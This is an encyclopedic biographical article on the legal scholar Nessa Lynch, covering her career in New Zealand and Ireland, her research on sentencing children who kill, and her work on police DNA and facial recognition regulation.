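# Nessa Lynch, legal scholar of youth justice and biometric technology

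## Education, academic posts and public appointments

Nessa Lynch is an Irish legal scholar who holds the Matheson chair in law, innovation and technology at University College Cork (UCC). She studies youth justice, which covers the separate law, courts and procedures for children and young people accused of offences, and the regulation of biometric technology, especially the use of facial recognition by police and other public bodies. She spent most of her career in New Zealand, first as a legal academic and then for two years as a senior manager in the national police service. She now sits on the body that oversees Ireland's police, and UCC also lists her as chair of the panel that advises New Zealand Police on new technology.

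Lynch first specialised in youth justice. In 2021 her biography for University College Cork's *Children Act 2001 at 20*, an event on Irish youth justice law, still listed it as her primary interest, ahead of biometrics. Her present post is in law and technology, but she still edits the journal *Youth Justice* with a colleague, and her New Zealand textbook on the subject remains in print.

Biometric information is data about a person's body or behaviour that can identify them, such as a face, fingerprint or DNA profile. Facial recognition technology (FRT) is software that turns a face image into a numerical template and compares it with stored templates. Verification compares one face with one template, for instance to check that a passport belongs to the traveller presenting it. Identification compares one face with many templates in a database or watchlist. The difference affects the risk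 of error as well as privacy. If the software wrongly matches two strangers once in every 100,000 comparisons, a passport check runs that risk once, while a search through 100,000 stored faces produces one false match on average. Police can run identification live, scanning everyone who passes a camera, or retrospectively, on images or footage they already hold, such as a still from a shop's security camera. New Zealand Police use retrospective FRT but not live FRT, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *New Zealand AI in crime detection* (2026).

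### Cork, Otago and Wellington

Lynch comes from Cork, where she completed a BCL (bachelor of civil law) in 2003 and an LLM (master of laws) in 2004. In 2005 she moved to New Zealand for doctoral study at the University of Otago. *Nessa Lynch*, an earlier and fuller version of her University College Cork staff profile, dates the PhD to 2009. By then she was already teaching at Victoria University of Wellington, which had employed her since 28 April 2008.

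She stayed at Wellington for almost fourteen years. She became an associate professor only in the second half of that period, although UCC's summaries give her that title throughout. She was still a senior lecturer in June 2016, according to the New Zealand Law Foundation's notice about her study of police DNA powers, *VUW research publication examines the state's power to obtain and retain DNA* (2016). By July 2019, when she joined a government advisory group on data, she was an associate professor. The university gave her awards for early-career research in 2014 and public engagement in 2017, and she directed postgraduate studies in the law faculty from 2019.

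In 2011 and 2012, Lynch served on a group advising the Independent Police Conduct Authority on the detention of children and young people. From 2014 to 2022, she was academic advisor to the Youth Court's education committee, part of the Institute of Judicial Studies. She also worked on secondment at the Ministry of Justice as a principal advisor in a group working on criminal justice reform. University College Cork dates the secondment to a single week, 1 to 7 February 2018, which may be a typing error.

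### Two years at the Police College

On 1 March 2022 Lynch became academic director of New Zealand Police's training college, the Royal New Zealand Police College, which trains recruits and runs courses for serving officers. She and Andrew Chen, a computer systems engineer by training, had just finished a review of facial recognition for the police, which Victoria University of Wellington announced in *Expert review puts spotlight on police use of facial recognition technology* (2021). According to her biography at Ireland's Policing and Community Safety Authority, her post covered the college and "training quality assurance". She also chaired the police's Training Approvals and Quality Board from 2022 to 2024.

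The college was under some strain when Lynch arrived. The deputy commissioner who had commissioned an independent review of it said the review found "lots of things" that needed work, according to *Warwick Morehu learning something new every day*, a New Zealand Police Association article about the college's director of training. These included the college's academic framework, the type of training staff it employed and its connections to real-world policing. A second review, of the entire training process, began soon after Morehu took up his post in February 2022, and police had not published its findings when the article appeared. Meanwhile, the college was producing hundreds of new officers towards a target of 1,800. It had three directors: Superintendent Morehu for training, Superintendent Andrew Mortimore for leadership and development, and Lynch for the academic side. Morehu said this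 arrangement was quite different from the previous one and thought it was working well "so far".

At the college, Lynch led the creation of an independent advisory board and helped select its nine members, who first met on 31 May 2023, according to New Zealand Police's *Community perspective on training* (2023). The board was to provide a community view on matters such as the quality of training material, bicultural approaches to learning and the campus. It could recommend changes, but the police executive and the college's leadership were responsible for acting on them.

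Lynch still did some work on technology in these two years. From 2022 until 2023 or 2024 (her profile lists both dates), she belonged to a trans-Tasman working group on guidelines for artificial intelligence in policing. She held this committee seat alongside her job, which the police, their association and the Irish authority all describe in terms of the college and its training.

### The Matheson post

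Lynch's employment with the police ended on 16 February 2024. The same day, *FRT expert joins UCC School of Law* (2024), in Ireland's Law Society Gazette, reported her next appointment. She took up the Matheson lectureship in law, innovation and technology at University College Cork that April, and by 2026 her title was Matheson Professor.

The post is named after its sponsor, Matheson, a large Irish law firm. University College Cork (UCC) and Matheson announced a five-year partnership in March 2023, so the funding was originally due to run until 2028. According to the university's *Launch of the UCC and Matheson Innovation Partnership*, the partnership supports the lectureship, a scholarship for at least one PhD student, lectures and a hackathon. The university did not state the sum. Its dean of law, Mark Poustie, thanked the firm for its "generous sponsorship" and expected the post to help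 explore how the law should deal with AI.

Matheson has an interest in that subject. Its managing partner, Michael Jackson, said in Irish Legal News' *Dr Nessa Lynch joins UCC as Matheson lecturer* that the firm has a long history of advising some of the world's largest technology companies on Irish legal issues. Lynch, who writes about how far the law should restrain a technology, therefore holds a post that technology companies' lawyers help to fund. This matters less for most of her work on facial recognition, which concerns what the state may do, than for the part of her remit at Cork that covers the European Union's AI rules, which bind companies directly. Jackson said that he looked forward to "collaborating" with her and her colleagues, but neither he nor the university mentioned the firm having any say over what she publishes.

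The remit also covers AI in the courts and in legal practice, and children's rights in relation to new technology. Lynch teaches criminal law to undergraduates and subjects including cybercrime, child justice and emerging technology to postgraduates. From February 2024 to February 2026, a €15,131 grant supported a project on technology-enabled surveillance and the limits of state power. She joined the executive board of UCC's Centre for Criminal Justice and Human Rights within weeks of arriving. She also stayed connected to Wellington as a research fellow of the law faculty there from 2022.

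### Advisory groups in New Zealand

Most of the public bodies on which Lynch has served can only give advice. The first to deal with biometrics was an expert group at the New Zealand Law Commission, the state's law reform agency, which was reviewing the statute on police use of DNA. The Commission wanted the group to provide technical expertise and a range of perspectives. It also consulted Lynch on the review's terms of reference, and she was an expert advisor to the inquiry from 2016 to 2021. The Commission delivered its report in December 2020. Lynch disclosed both roles when she commented on the report for the Science Media Centre, arguing for independent oversight of the DNA databank and suggesting that the government look at the governance of biometrics more generally, including fingerprints and facial images.

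Scoop's *Stats NZ convenes Data Ethics Advisory Group* (2019) lists Lynch among the founding members of the group, with the biochemist Juliet Gerrard, then the prime minister's chief science advisor, as chair. Liz MacPherson, head of the statistics agency Stats NZ and the government's chief data steward, convened it in July 2019 to consider the use of data across government. A report the year before had described how agencies were using algorithms, and there were few ways of assuring the public that they were using them appropriately. Agencies could ask the group to comment on a new use of data, and it could raise concerns with the data steward. It did not advise ministers, and it had no power of "endorsement, approval, direction or veto", according to data.govt.nz's *Data Ethics Advisory Group Terms of Reference* (2019).

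Lynch later became chair of the Data Ethics Advisory Group. UCC's biographies call her its chair, but Stats NZ staff called her the "interim chair" in emails from February 2022, which the agency released in answer to a request on FYI, a website for official information requests. The group was at best barely active in this period. Its terms of reference had provided for four meetings a year, but a staff member who searched the files could find only one since October 2020, held on 3 December of that year, and no minutes of it. The consultancy Martin Jenkins had finished a review of the group in November 2020, and fifteen months later officials were still considering its future. Lynch's time on the group ended in 2022. Colin Simpson, another founding member, chairs it according to data.govt.nz's *Data Ethics Advisory Group members*.

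UCC's earlier profile lists Lynch as independent advisor to the Cross-Government Biometrics Group in 2020–21 and as its independent observer in 2021–22, but does not explain what the group does. These could be successive roles, or one role with an error in the dates. In 2021 and 2022 she also chaired a group that advised the Civil Aviation Authority on a trial of biometric technology in airports. Since 2024 she has been an expert advisor to the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, for its inquiry into visual identification evidence.

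Her longest-running connection with police technology is through the Expert Panel on Emergent Technologies, which New Zealand Police set up in 2021 to get outside advice on ethics and policy. New Zealand Police's *Expert panel on technology confirms terms of reference* (2021) describes the panel's role as advising the Commissioner of Police on proposals to trial new technology and on the algorithms that police use. Police decide which proposals and algorithms to refer to it. The panel has typically met about four times a year and has considered subjects including automatic number plate recognition, a tool for analysing sentiment on social media and a draft policy on generative AI. It advises police in confidence, and they have committed to publishing its advice where they can.

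A consulting firm examined the panel in May 2023 and found that its advice had led police to refine some proposals and had stopped some development altogether, according to New Zealand Police's *Expert panel on emergent technologies*. The firm added that the panel's effect was hard to judge because few of the technologies had yet gone all the way from development to use. It also wanted the advice to be easier for the public to find.

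Lynch first dealt with the panel in 2021, when its members commented on a draft of the review she wrote with Chen. She joined it in 2024, the year she left her police job, and UCC's newest profile lists her as chair. The police website still lists Michael Macaulay as chair and Lynch as an ordinary member with her old title of lecturer, so it is probably out of date. The date of the change is unclear.

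### Ireland's policing authority

Her Irish appointment, to the Policing and Community Safety Authority, carries more legal weight. The Authority is a statutory body with a standing duty to oversee and assess the performance of An Garda Síochána, the national police service, whereas a New Zealand advisory panel acts only when the police send it a proposal. The Authority took over the functions of the Policing Authority and the Garda Síochána Inspectorate and has stronger inspection powers, according to eolas Magazine's *A new era of independent policing oversight*.

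Ireland's Policing and Community Safety Authority has nine members, whom the government appoints after a selection process run by the state's Public Appointments Service. The governing Act calls for experience or expertise in areas including policing, human rights and data protection, according to the Authority's publication *The Authority*. The government named Lynch as a member in October 2024. The then justice minister intended the Act to take effect that December, but the Authority did not start work until April 2025. Lynch was the only academic on any of the new oversight bodies, according to University College Cork's *Dr Nessa Lynch Appointed to Ireland’s Policing and Community Safety Authority*. She said she hoped to contribute "particularly in regulation and assurance of emerging technology, and human rights and policing".

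## Research on children in the criminal justice system

Lynch's first research was on the youth justice system that New Zealand created in 1989, which keeps most young people out of court. Police deal with minor offending through diversion, usually a warning or an informal plan that might include an apology or community work. More serious cases go to the Youth Court, which has its own judges and procedures. Family group conferences fall between the two. In these meetings, the young person, relatives, the victim and officials try to agree on a response. Unless police have arrested the young person, they generally cannot lay charges until a conference has considered the case.

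Because these meetings are informal, a young person may admit an offence just to get the matter over with, or accept a plan harsher than a judge would have ordered. Lynch wrote about legal rights in the conference in a 2007 article, published while she was a doctoral student. In 2010 she examined restorative justice, in which the offender and victim work out how to repair the harm, from a children's rights perspective. The two can conflict because a restorative meeting gives weight to the victim's needs, while children's rights law puts the child's interests first. In a 2018 article she considered cases in which the victim is also a child.

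Her textbook, *Youth Justice in New Zealand*, came out in 2012, with new editions in 2016 and 2019, the year New Zealand extended the youth justice system to most 17-year-olds.

### Children who kill

Children as young as ten can be tried for murder in the High Court, rather than the Youth Court, under the same sentencing law as adults. A judge must impose life imprisonment unless it would be "manifestly unjust", as the Court of Appeal of New Zealand explained in *Dickey v R* (2023). An offender sentenced to life must serve at least ten years before they can get parole. The minimum rises to 17 years for murders with certain features, such as great brutality or a break-in, again unless that would be manifestly unjust.

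In *Manifest injustice?* (2018), Lynch used New Zealand as a case study to examine whether judges used their discretion as a "safety valve" to protect young offenders. She found that they did so only in part. They moderated the longest minimum periods, but discretion alone did not ensure proportionate and humane sentences.

In 2008, 17-year-old Courtney Churchward and a 14-year-old cousin beat a frail man of 78 to death while burgling his home. The Court of Appeal cut her minimum period in prison from 17 years to 13 in 2011 but left the life sentence in place, according to Crown Law's *Respondent's Submissions on Applications for Extension of Time to Appeal Sentence* (2026). The *Dickey* judgment recorded that courts had convicted 40 adolescents and 131 young adults of murder since the Sentencing Act of 2002, and that only one person in each group had received a fixed term instead of life.

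Lynch suggested that two legislative rules might work better: a cap on sentence length, and a requirement to show a risk to public safety before imprisoning a young person. Canada caps youth sentences. The maximum for first-degree murder is ten years, generally with no more than six in custody, although prosecutors can ask for an adult sentence instead.

Another of her articles, *Towards a Principled Legal Response to Children Who Kill* (2018), widened the comparison to other common-law countries. Most of them tried and sentenced children for homicide in the adult system. Reforms had made that system milder by adjusting trial procedure or lowering the starting point for sentences, but had not replaced it. Lynch proposed a separate jurisdiction for children, with custody only as a last resort and only where there was a risk to the public. She also wanted an automatic ban on publishing details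 that identify the child, because she thought society's main interest was in the child eventually rejoining it.

She repeated part of this in a 2021 paper with the psychologist Ian Lambie, the Children's Commissioner Andrew Becroft and a law student. They argued that no child or young person should face trial or sentencing in an adult court, according to the University of Auckland's *Youth justice experts call for urgent law changes to reduce harm* (2021).

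Lynch worked with the Dutch legal scholar Yannick van den Brink on a study of sentences for serious violent and sexual offences by young people, *De strafmaat voor jeugdige daders van ernstige gewelds- en zedenmisdrijven* (2020), which the Dutch justice ministry published. In *Beyond the Life Sentence* (2021), they added several European civil-law countries to the earlier common-law research and asked what a sentence for murder that respected children's rights would look like. They found that children around the world still received indeterminate or very long periods of detention, contrary to international standards, and that courts had little guidance on alternatives. They set out to build a framework from recent guidance by the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, while accepting that victims and the public have a legitimate interest in safety and accountability. Lynch, van den Brink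 and Louise Forde later edited a book on serious offending by children, which includes a chapter by Lynch and the youth justice scholar Faith Gordon on homicide in the southern hemisphere.

International standards on life imprisonment for children are not fully settled. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child forbids life imprisonment without the possibility of release and requires that detention last for the shortest appropriate time. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child urges states to abolish all life sentences for children. In *Dickey*, the Court of Appeal held that the international instruments do not prohibit life imprisonment with parole, though they can inform a judge's view of what is unjust.

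### The case for severe sentences

Supporters of severe sentences start from the value of the life taken. The judges in *Dickey* noted that society sees a life sentence as "just deserts" for killing someone deliberately or recklessly. In an earlier case, *R v Rapira* (2003), the Court of Appeal reasoned that youth alone could not make a life sentence unjust, because a teenager convicted of murder must have had the intent or foresight that the offence requires. Public safety can also count against young offenders, because the impulsiveness that reduces their blame may make them dangerous. Bereaved families are likely to see anything less than a life sentence as out of proportion to their loss.

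*Why a new approach to sentencing children convicted of murder is needed* is an opinion article about Irish law by Lynch and Ursula Kilkelly, a children's rights scholar at University College Cork. They argue that teenagers are bad at judging risks and consequences, especially under stress, and have an unusually large capacity to change. In their view, long sentences in adult prisons and sentences with no fixed end make it harder for them to return to society. In Ireland, a child starts a sentence in a specialist detention centre but then moves to an adult prison, which they say largely undoes the benefit. They accept that some children will need "a significant period of detention", but they want the law to treat children according to their age, not the seriousness of the offence, and to make reintegration the purpose of a sentence instead of punishment.

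This is a good answer on public safety. Most young murderers in New Zealand get parole soon after they become eligible, so what prison does to them affects the public. It is less convincing on what offenders deserve. If children are less culpable, that is a reason to punish them less, but it doesn't show that punishment should stop being an aim. Under the test Lynch proposed in 2018, a court could not imprison a child who had killed but posed no further danger. She needs the human rights standards to support that conclusion, and someone who thinks murder deserves punishment for its own sake has little reason to accept them.

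### Expert evidence in *R v Brown*

Lynch's comparative research reached the Court of Appeal through a case that University College Cork lists as *R v Brown*. The court decided it together with two other appeals as *Dickey v R*. Christopher Brown was 19 when he helped organise an attack on Jack McAllister in Invercargill in June 2017. Another member of the group stabbed McAllister 14 times. Brown knew about the knife and kicked McAllister as he tried to escape. Brown had passed through as many as 57 foster homes between the ages of three and six, and had an IQ of 76. The High Court gave him a life sentence with a minimum of ten years.

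Lynch's report, filed on Brown's behalf, examined sentencing policy in New Zealand and the treatment of similar cases abroad. She identified eight cases in Victoria in which defendants under 18 had received fixed terms for murder, with minimum periods of six to 15 years. In New South Wales, everyone under 18 sentenced for murder under a 1999 law had received a fixed term, though the minimum periods were long. South Australia makes life imprisonment mandatory for murder, but a court there had set a minimum of six years for a 14-year-old.

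The Court of Appeal described Lynch as an authority on how criminal justice applies to young people. Her research showed that courts in other countries often gave young adults fixed terms for murder, which the judges considered "of some relevance" to whether a life sentence was unjust. But they said those countries had exempted young people by statute. New Zealand's Parliament had not, and the judges said they could not create an exemption themselves. The Crown conceded that New Zealand was "out of step" with the countries it usually compares itself to.

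All three appeals succeeded. The court held that it was no longer right to give youth little weight against the public interest in denouncing murder, as the court had in *Rapira*. Youth alone would still generally not make a life sentence manifestly unjust, but youth combined with other mitigating factors could. The court reasoned that scientists now knew more about adolescent brains, that judges now gave larger discounts for personal circumstances, and that Parliament had abolished the early parole on which the *Rapira* court had relied.

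The court started Brown's sentence at 18 years and deducted time for his background, mental health, youth and the effect of prison on him. That left about six years, which the judges thought inadequate for murder, so they doubled it to 12 years, with a minimum of six.

Lynch's evidence clearly informed the court's survey of other countries in *Dickey*, but nothing in the judgment shows that it changed the result. The court cited none of her articles. In explaining why it reduced Brown's sentence, it relied on the medical and psychological evidence, including Lambie's, and did not mention Lynch's report. Another legal academic, Anna High, had filed a similar report for Georgia Dickey. The judgment supports a more modest claim than UCC's statement that Lynch had a "significant impact" on the use of life sentences for children.

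The decision also left sentencing to judges' discretion, which Lynch had found insufficient in 2018. In *App Submissions*, Churchward's lawyers, de Groot, Conder and Hohaia (2026), argue that *Dickey* has transformed sentencing and that Churchward would almost certainly receive a fixed term today. But RNZ (2025) reported that the Court of Appeal refused to reopen the life sentence of Kayleb Renata, another young murderer, because it thought *Dickey* would probably have made no difference. The Supreme Court dismissed his application in *Renata v R* (2025).

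Churchward and her cousin asked the Supreme Court in October 2025 for permission to appeal more than ten years late. The court scheduled a hearing for August 2026, according to the Supreme Court of New Zealand's *Case History Synopsis* (2026). Crown Law opposes the request, arguing that their life sentences would be justified even by current standards and that old sentences should not be reopened unless there has been a substantial injustice.

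### The Irish Supreme Court

Irish law changed in March 2025, after Lynch and Kilkelly had called for reform, when the Supreme Court ruled that a life sentence is not mandatory for a child convicted of murder. Judges should impose one only in exceptional cases, where the child's intentions and actions resembled an adult's, according to vLex's summary of *Director of Public Prosecution v CC and Another*. The court also held that it is unconstitutional for judges to sentence a child and reserve a power to review the sentence later, as The Irish Times reported in *Practice of reviewing children's sentences unconstitutional, Supreme Court rules* (2025).

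This is only part of what Lynch and Kilkelly wanted. A child can still receive a life sentence because of the nature of the crime, whereas they would make age decisive. Two months later, Lynch still described Ireland as an outlier in Europe, according to the Irish Examiner's *'Ireland an outlier' for serving life sentences on children, expert says*. She also gave a conference talk on the case that year, *Showing up the Gaps in Child Justice* (2025).

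### Young adults

At 19, Brown was too old to count as a child under the UN convention. Lynch had already written about his age group in a 2021 article with S. Woodwark. In 2022 the Borrin Foundation, a New Zealand legal charity, published her report *Young Adults in the Criminal Justice System in Aotearoa New Zealand*, which proposed a framework for reform.

The scientific argument for treating young adults differently is that the parts of the brain that control impulses and planning may not fully mature until about 25. Scotland adopted sentencing guidelines in 2022 that apply up to that age, whereas New Zealand law allows life imprisonment without parole from the age of 18. But applying the argument up to 25 rather than 18 covers many more offenders. In the New Zealand murder figures, young adults outnumber adolescents by more than three to one.

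In Churchward's case, The Law Association of New Zealand's *Submissions on Behalf of the Law Association Intervening Counsel* (2026) cite the report in a footnote, alongside scientific sources, to support the claim that youth extends to around age 25.

### Technology in child justice

In 2021 Lynch and Kilkelly published an article on children's rights and the technology that justice systems adopted during Covid-19. A video hearing can spare a child a long journey, but it can also make it harder for the child to follow the case or speak privately with a lawyer. *Upholding children's rights in remote hearings in child justice systems* (2025), which Lynch wrote with Oscar O'Meara, draws lessons from Ireland, Romania, Spain and Ukraine. Lynch and four others also wrote *Technology & Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Child Justice Systems* (2024), a policy brief for the children's rights charity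 Terre des hommes. It covers the risks and opportunities of four uses of digital technology, and criticizes the lack of attention to their effect on children.

Her work on children and facial recognition includes a 2023 chapter with Gordon and Liz Campbell, with whom she had earlier studied police DNA powers over young suspects. In *Emerging Technologies in Youth Justice Systems*, Lynch summarises a study she co-wrote, probably this chapter. The study found that facial recognition can affect children's procedural rights in the justice system, and that it also affects children in schools and at protests such as those of the youth climate movement. Minority and Indigenous children may bear more of the harm, either because the software is biased or because of where the authorities install it, and better software would fix only the bias.

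In the same article, Lynch warns about predictive policing, which uses data to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it. Children in trouble with the law have often had contact with welfare and mental health services, so the state holds a lot of data about them. Police also collect information about children when dealing with the children's relatives. Lynch argues that predictions from such data can increase surveillance of communities that police already watch closely.

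Lynch approves of the European Union's decision to draw "redlines" in its AI Act, which she says bans predictive policing based on individual risk factors. The ban is narrower, applying to predictions of offending only if they are based solely on profiling or personality traits. She would allow new uses of such technology with children if they have safeguards and serve the child's best interests, and she wants children to help design the rules.

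## From police DNA powers to the 2020 facial recognition report

Lynch came to biometrics through her work on young suspects. In "Competing Paradigms?", an article in *Youth Justice*, Liz Campbell and Lynch (2012) examined how police powers to take and keep DNA fit with the aims of youth justice. Campbell had written about DNA and human rights, and Lynch about young people's rights in the justice system. They chose to study New Zealand and Scotland, which both had a reputation for keeping young people out of court and avoiding stigma. Both had recently given police wider DNA powers.

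Police keep DNA profiles to compare them with samples from later or unsolved crimes, a practice lawyers call speculative searching. A child on the databank therefore remains a possible suspect for years, even though youth justice aims to help that child move on. Campbell and Lynch accepted that DNA helps police solve crimes and can clear innocent people. But clearing a suspect usually requires only a comparison with the sample from the crime under investigation, so this benefit justifies taking DNA more than keeping it. European and American courts had allowed states to keep the DNA of convicted adults. The law on people without convictions was less settled, and children had received less attention.

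Lynch and Campbell then spent three years studying DNA powers over suspects in general, funded by a New Zealand Law Foundation grant that University College Cork puts at €52,988. They wrote up the results with Elena Mok and Alexandra Flaus in a book, *The Collection and Retention of DNA from Suspects in New Zealand*. The university dates the book to 2015, but Lynch's later work dates it to 2016.

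Their main concern was who decides whether to take a DNA sample. Reforms had moved that power from the courts to the police, making them "both investigator and decision-maker", as Lynch put it in Victoria University of Wellington's *How far is too far?* Other reforms had lengthened the list of offences for which police could demand a sample and extended the power to some minors. About 3.5% of the population was in the databank, a high share by international standards. The governing Act was 20 years old, and the government had never formally reviewed it. The Law Commission later reviewed it, with Lynch as an advisor.

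Lynch had asked whose DNA police may add to a database, how long they may keep it, and who checks that they follow the rules. The same questions apply to a police database of faces, and New Zealand law covered them only partly. Police could photograph people they had detained for an offence, and had to destroy the image if they decided not to press charges or the person was acquitted. But no independent body checked that they did so, and no statute governed when they could run a face through recognition software.

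The main difference is how police collect the data. They need access to someone's body to take DNA, usually by swabbing the mouth, whereas a camera can capture a face from across the street without the person knowing. Lynch made this comparison in *Facial recognition technology is here. New Zealand’s law is nowhere near ready* (2020), an article for the website The Spinoff. She wrote it after Ed Bridges, a Cardiff man whom South Wales Police had scanned with live FRT, won an appeal against the force. The appeal judges found that police had too much discretion over how they used the technology, but did not say that police needed specific legislation to use it, as they do for DNA and fingerprints.

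The lower court in the Bridges case had distinguished between physical intrusions, such as taking a swab, and non-physical ones, such as scanning a face. Lynch, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Recognition Technology in New Zealand*, called this distinction "too blunt". They argued that a scan could be more intrusive than fingerprinting because police can do it in secret. DNA still reveals much more about a person, as the Law Commission had noted. The main reasons to regulate facial recognition are therefore that it can be used secretly and on a large scale.

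### The project and its authors

The 2020 report came out of a project that Lynch began in June 2019 with a Law Foundation grant of more than $50,000, according to Victoria University of Wellington's *Facing up to the challenges of technology*. She led a team of four.

Campbell, by then a professor at Monash University in Australia, sat on the ethics group that advises British ministers on biometrics and forensics, and had chaired the ethics committee of an English police force. Joe Purshouse, a lecturer at the University of East Anglia, had written his doctoral thesis on the privacy rights of people under police surveillance. He and Campbell had published an article on police use of facial recognition in 2019, and they expanded it for the report's discussion of human rights. Marcin Betkier, Lynch's colleague at Wellington, specialised in data privacy. He had a master's degree in computer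 science and had worked in the technology industry for 15 years. The four made a joint submission to a Scottish Parliament inquiry on facial recognition in 2019.

They started by reviewing the literature and writing an issues paper. In October 2019 they held a workshop in Wellington for academics, people from business, and officials from the police, several ministries, the Law Commission and the Privacy Commissioner's office. Clare Garvie, who had studied American police databases at Georgetown University, and Rachel Dixon, a deputy privacy commissioner from Victoria, Australia, also took part. At a public panel that week, Dixon warned that once a machine has produced a match, it is very hard to persuade people that the match is wrong. Lynch said that facial recognition makes mistakes, as DNA matching does, and gave the example of a Dunedin supermarket whose system had misidentified someone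 when checking footage against a list of shoplifters.

Much of the report's evidence about New Zealand came from official documents, some of which journalists had obtained and shared. The authors did not test any software and left technical recommendations to others. They named no Māori organisation among those at the workshop, which is a weakness because they thought facial recognition was likely to affect Māori disproportionately. They recommended consulting Māori and including them in oversight.

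### Is a face scan a search?

No New Zealand statute specifically authorised or prohibited police use of facial recognition technology. The courts generally let police do whatever a private citizen may lawfully do. The authors preferred former chief justice Sian Elias's view that public officials need positive legal authority to act, but most of her colleagues had disagreed with her.

They therefore turned to section 21 of the New Zealand Bill of Rights Act, which protects people from unreasonable search and seizure. If scanning faces in public is a search, it has to be reasonable. They expected the issue to arise when a defendant tried to exclude evidence that police had obtained with FRT. They thought New Zealand law did not allow a direct challenge like the one Bridges brought.

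The closest precedent was *Lorigan v R*, a 2012 drugs case. Police had secretly set up an ordinary video camera, and later one with night vision, to film an area visible to anyone walking down the street. The Court of Appeal held that filming with the ordinary camera was not a search, because it hardly intruded on anyone's reasonable expectation of privacy. Filming with the night-vision camera was a search, because it captured what the naked eye could not see. Lynch and colleagues reasoned that using facial recognition technology would probably count as a search too, since it also does something a human observer cannot.

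The comparison is imperfect because a night-vision camera reveals what darkness would have hidden, whereas an FRT camera films faces that everyone can already see and compares them with stored images. A court might see this as a faster version of an officer recognising a wanted man. But no officer can recognise hundreds of thousands of people, and most people expect to be anonymous to the strangers they pass. The authors were less confident at the end of the report, where they wrote only that there was a "reasonable argument" that FRT in public might be a search.

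Even if a court accepted the argument, it might not help the defendant much. In *Lorigan*, the judges found the night-vision search reasonable because the camera covered a public road and no law prohibited it. A judge can also admit improperly obtained evidence if excluding it would be disproportionate. The authors concluded that police needed clear rules in advance, which would also help judges decide whether police had acted properly.

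### The 15 recommendations

Lynch and her co-authors did not want to restrict every use of facial recognition. They considered a voluntary one-to-one check low-risk if people had another way to get the same service, and sharing images between agencies medium-risk. High-risk uses included those that could track people or affect large numbers of them, and those with serious consequences, such as identifying someone in criminal proceedings.

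Some of the recommendations concerned the general law. The authors wanted the Privacy Act to give biometric information special protection, and to let people object to the use of their personal information, have it erased or transfer it elsewhere. They suggested a biometrics commissioner to oversee state agencies, a post Scotland had just created. The commissioner's duties could include checking that police destroyed photographs when the law required it. The authors also asked the Privacy Commissioner to issue a code of practice for biometric information, with stricter rules than for ordinary personal information. Similar codes already covered health and credit records.

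They wanted privacy impact assessments to be compulsory for high-risk projects, with at least a summary made public. They had found that agencies tended to assess effects on their own systems instead of on people. Some agencies also saw less need for an assessment when upgrading or replacing a system, but the authors argued that new software could create new risks. The police assessment of a new image system, dated October 2020, still treated the Bridges case as a win for the police, two months after the appeal court had ruled against them. The authors also wanted agencies to be open about their use of FRT, and called for a way to enforce the Algorithm Charter, a set of voluntary principles for government.

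They argued that police should not be able to run general searches of passport or driver's licence photographs, because those databases cover so much of the population. Police had queried immigration records more than 250,000 times in less than a year, but the authors could not find out how many of those queries involved photographs.

The report's most prominent recommendation for the police was a formal moratorium on live FRT. Police said they had no plans to use it, but new leadership could change that policy. The report also recommended that the government consider legislation on police use of biometrics, and that the police image database and new technology have independent oversight. Oversight had become more pressing after police staff tried the face-search app Clearview AI without consulting the Privacy Commissioner.

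The moratorium could end if the law imposed strict limits. The authors proposed allowing police to use FRT in public places only for serious crime, in specific locations, with reasonable suspicion, and with independent authorisation or oversight.

The third condition needs more explanation than they gave it. Police cannot reasonably suspect everyone who walks past a live FRT camera, so the condition makes sense only if it applies to the people on the watchlist. Their proposal that police should have reasonable suspicion before searching stored images has the same problem. A picture of a burglar gives police grounds to suspect the person in it, but not the thousands of people whose photographs they search.

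### Firearms licence photographs

The police image system is an example of what worried Lynch and her co-authors. It held about 1.85 million images of 800,000 people, and police expected to add 50,000 a year. They could keep these images after a conviction, a discharge without conviction, certain Youth Court orders or diversion. They also had around 250,000 photographs of firearms licence holders, roughly one New Zealander in 20.

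Police planned to let officers submit a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera, and compare it with both sets of photographs and with smaller sets, such as missing persons. The supplier, DataWorks Plus, said the software would produce a shortlist of the 100 best matches for an investigator to examine. Most people on any such list would have nothing to do with the crime. At a hypothetical error rate of one in 100,000 comparisons, searching the 1.85 million images would produce about 18 false matches. Searching the licence photographs as well would add two or three more, all of people who were in the database only because they had applied to own a gun.

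Lynch and colleagues accepted that police held the photographs lawfully, but questioned whether police could lawfully use them in this way. Police had told applicants that the photographs were for the purposes of the Arms Act, which governs firearms. When police issue licences, they act as a regulator, not as criminal investigators. The authors thought that a search might be justified if police suspected that a banned person was applying under a false name, but not as a routine part of other investigations.

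Police could reply, correctly, that a licence holder who commits a crime has no right to be harder to identify than anyone else, but the same argument would justify searching the photographs of everyone with a passport or a driver's licence. The authors' objection is harder to answer because it depends on why the state collected the photograph. But they overstated it by describing the other categories, apart from missing persons, as people with proven offending, since the system also appeared to contain photographs that some children had provided voluntarily.

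The authors asked police to review whether to keep the licence photographs alongside those of offenders. They also questioned keeping children's images, given the different principles of youth justice, much as Lynch and Campbell had questioned keeping children's DNA. They pointed out that police did not keep all DNA profiles indefinitely, and suggested publishing figures on the ethnicity of people in the image database, as already happened with DNA.

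### The biometric privacy code

New Zealand now has a privacy code for biometrics, but in October 2021 the Privacy Commissioner's office said that existing privacy law was "currently sufficient" to regulate biometrics, according to *NZ privacy commissioner outlines regulation of biometrics* (2021), a notice from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The office set out this view in a paper that partly responded to concerns about facial recognition. The office's announcement of the paper, *Taking the measure of biometrics*, mentioned the Law Foundation report's call for more regulation.

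By August 2022, the office was seriously considering a code. It noted that the Law Commission and the Privacy Foundation had both recommended one, according to the law firm Bell Gully's *Biometrics and privacy* (2022). The Law Commission made its recommendation in 2011, nine years before Lynch and her co-authors made theirs.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner published a draft of the code in April 2024 and received 250 submissions, 180 of them from members of the public. University College Cork lists one by Lynch. *Report back on consultation* (2024) summarises the responses without attributing any to her, so it does not show whether hers changed the code. In December 2024, the barrister Ben Keith reviewed a later draft for the Commissioner. His review, *Draft Biometric Processing Privacy Code*, cited the 2020 report twice, once on the uses of biometrics and once as an example of the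 calls for reform. The 2020 report was therefore part of the debate that led to the code, but there is no evidence that it was decisive.

The Commissioner issued the code on 21 July 2025, and it came into force on 3 November, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Biometric Processing Privacy Code*. Organisations already using biometrics had until 3 August 2026 to comply.

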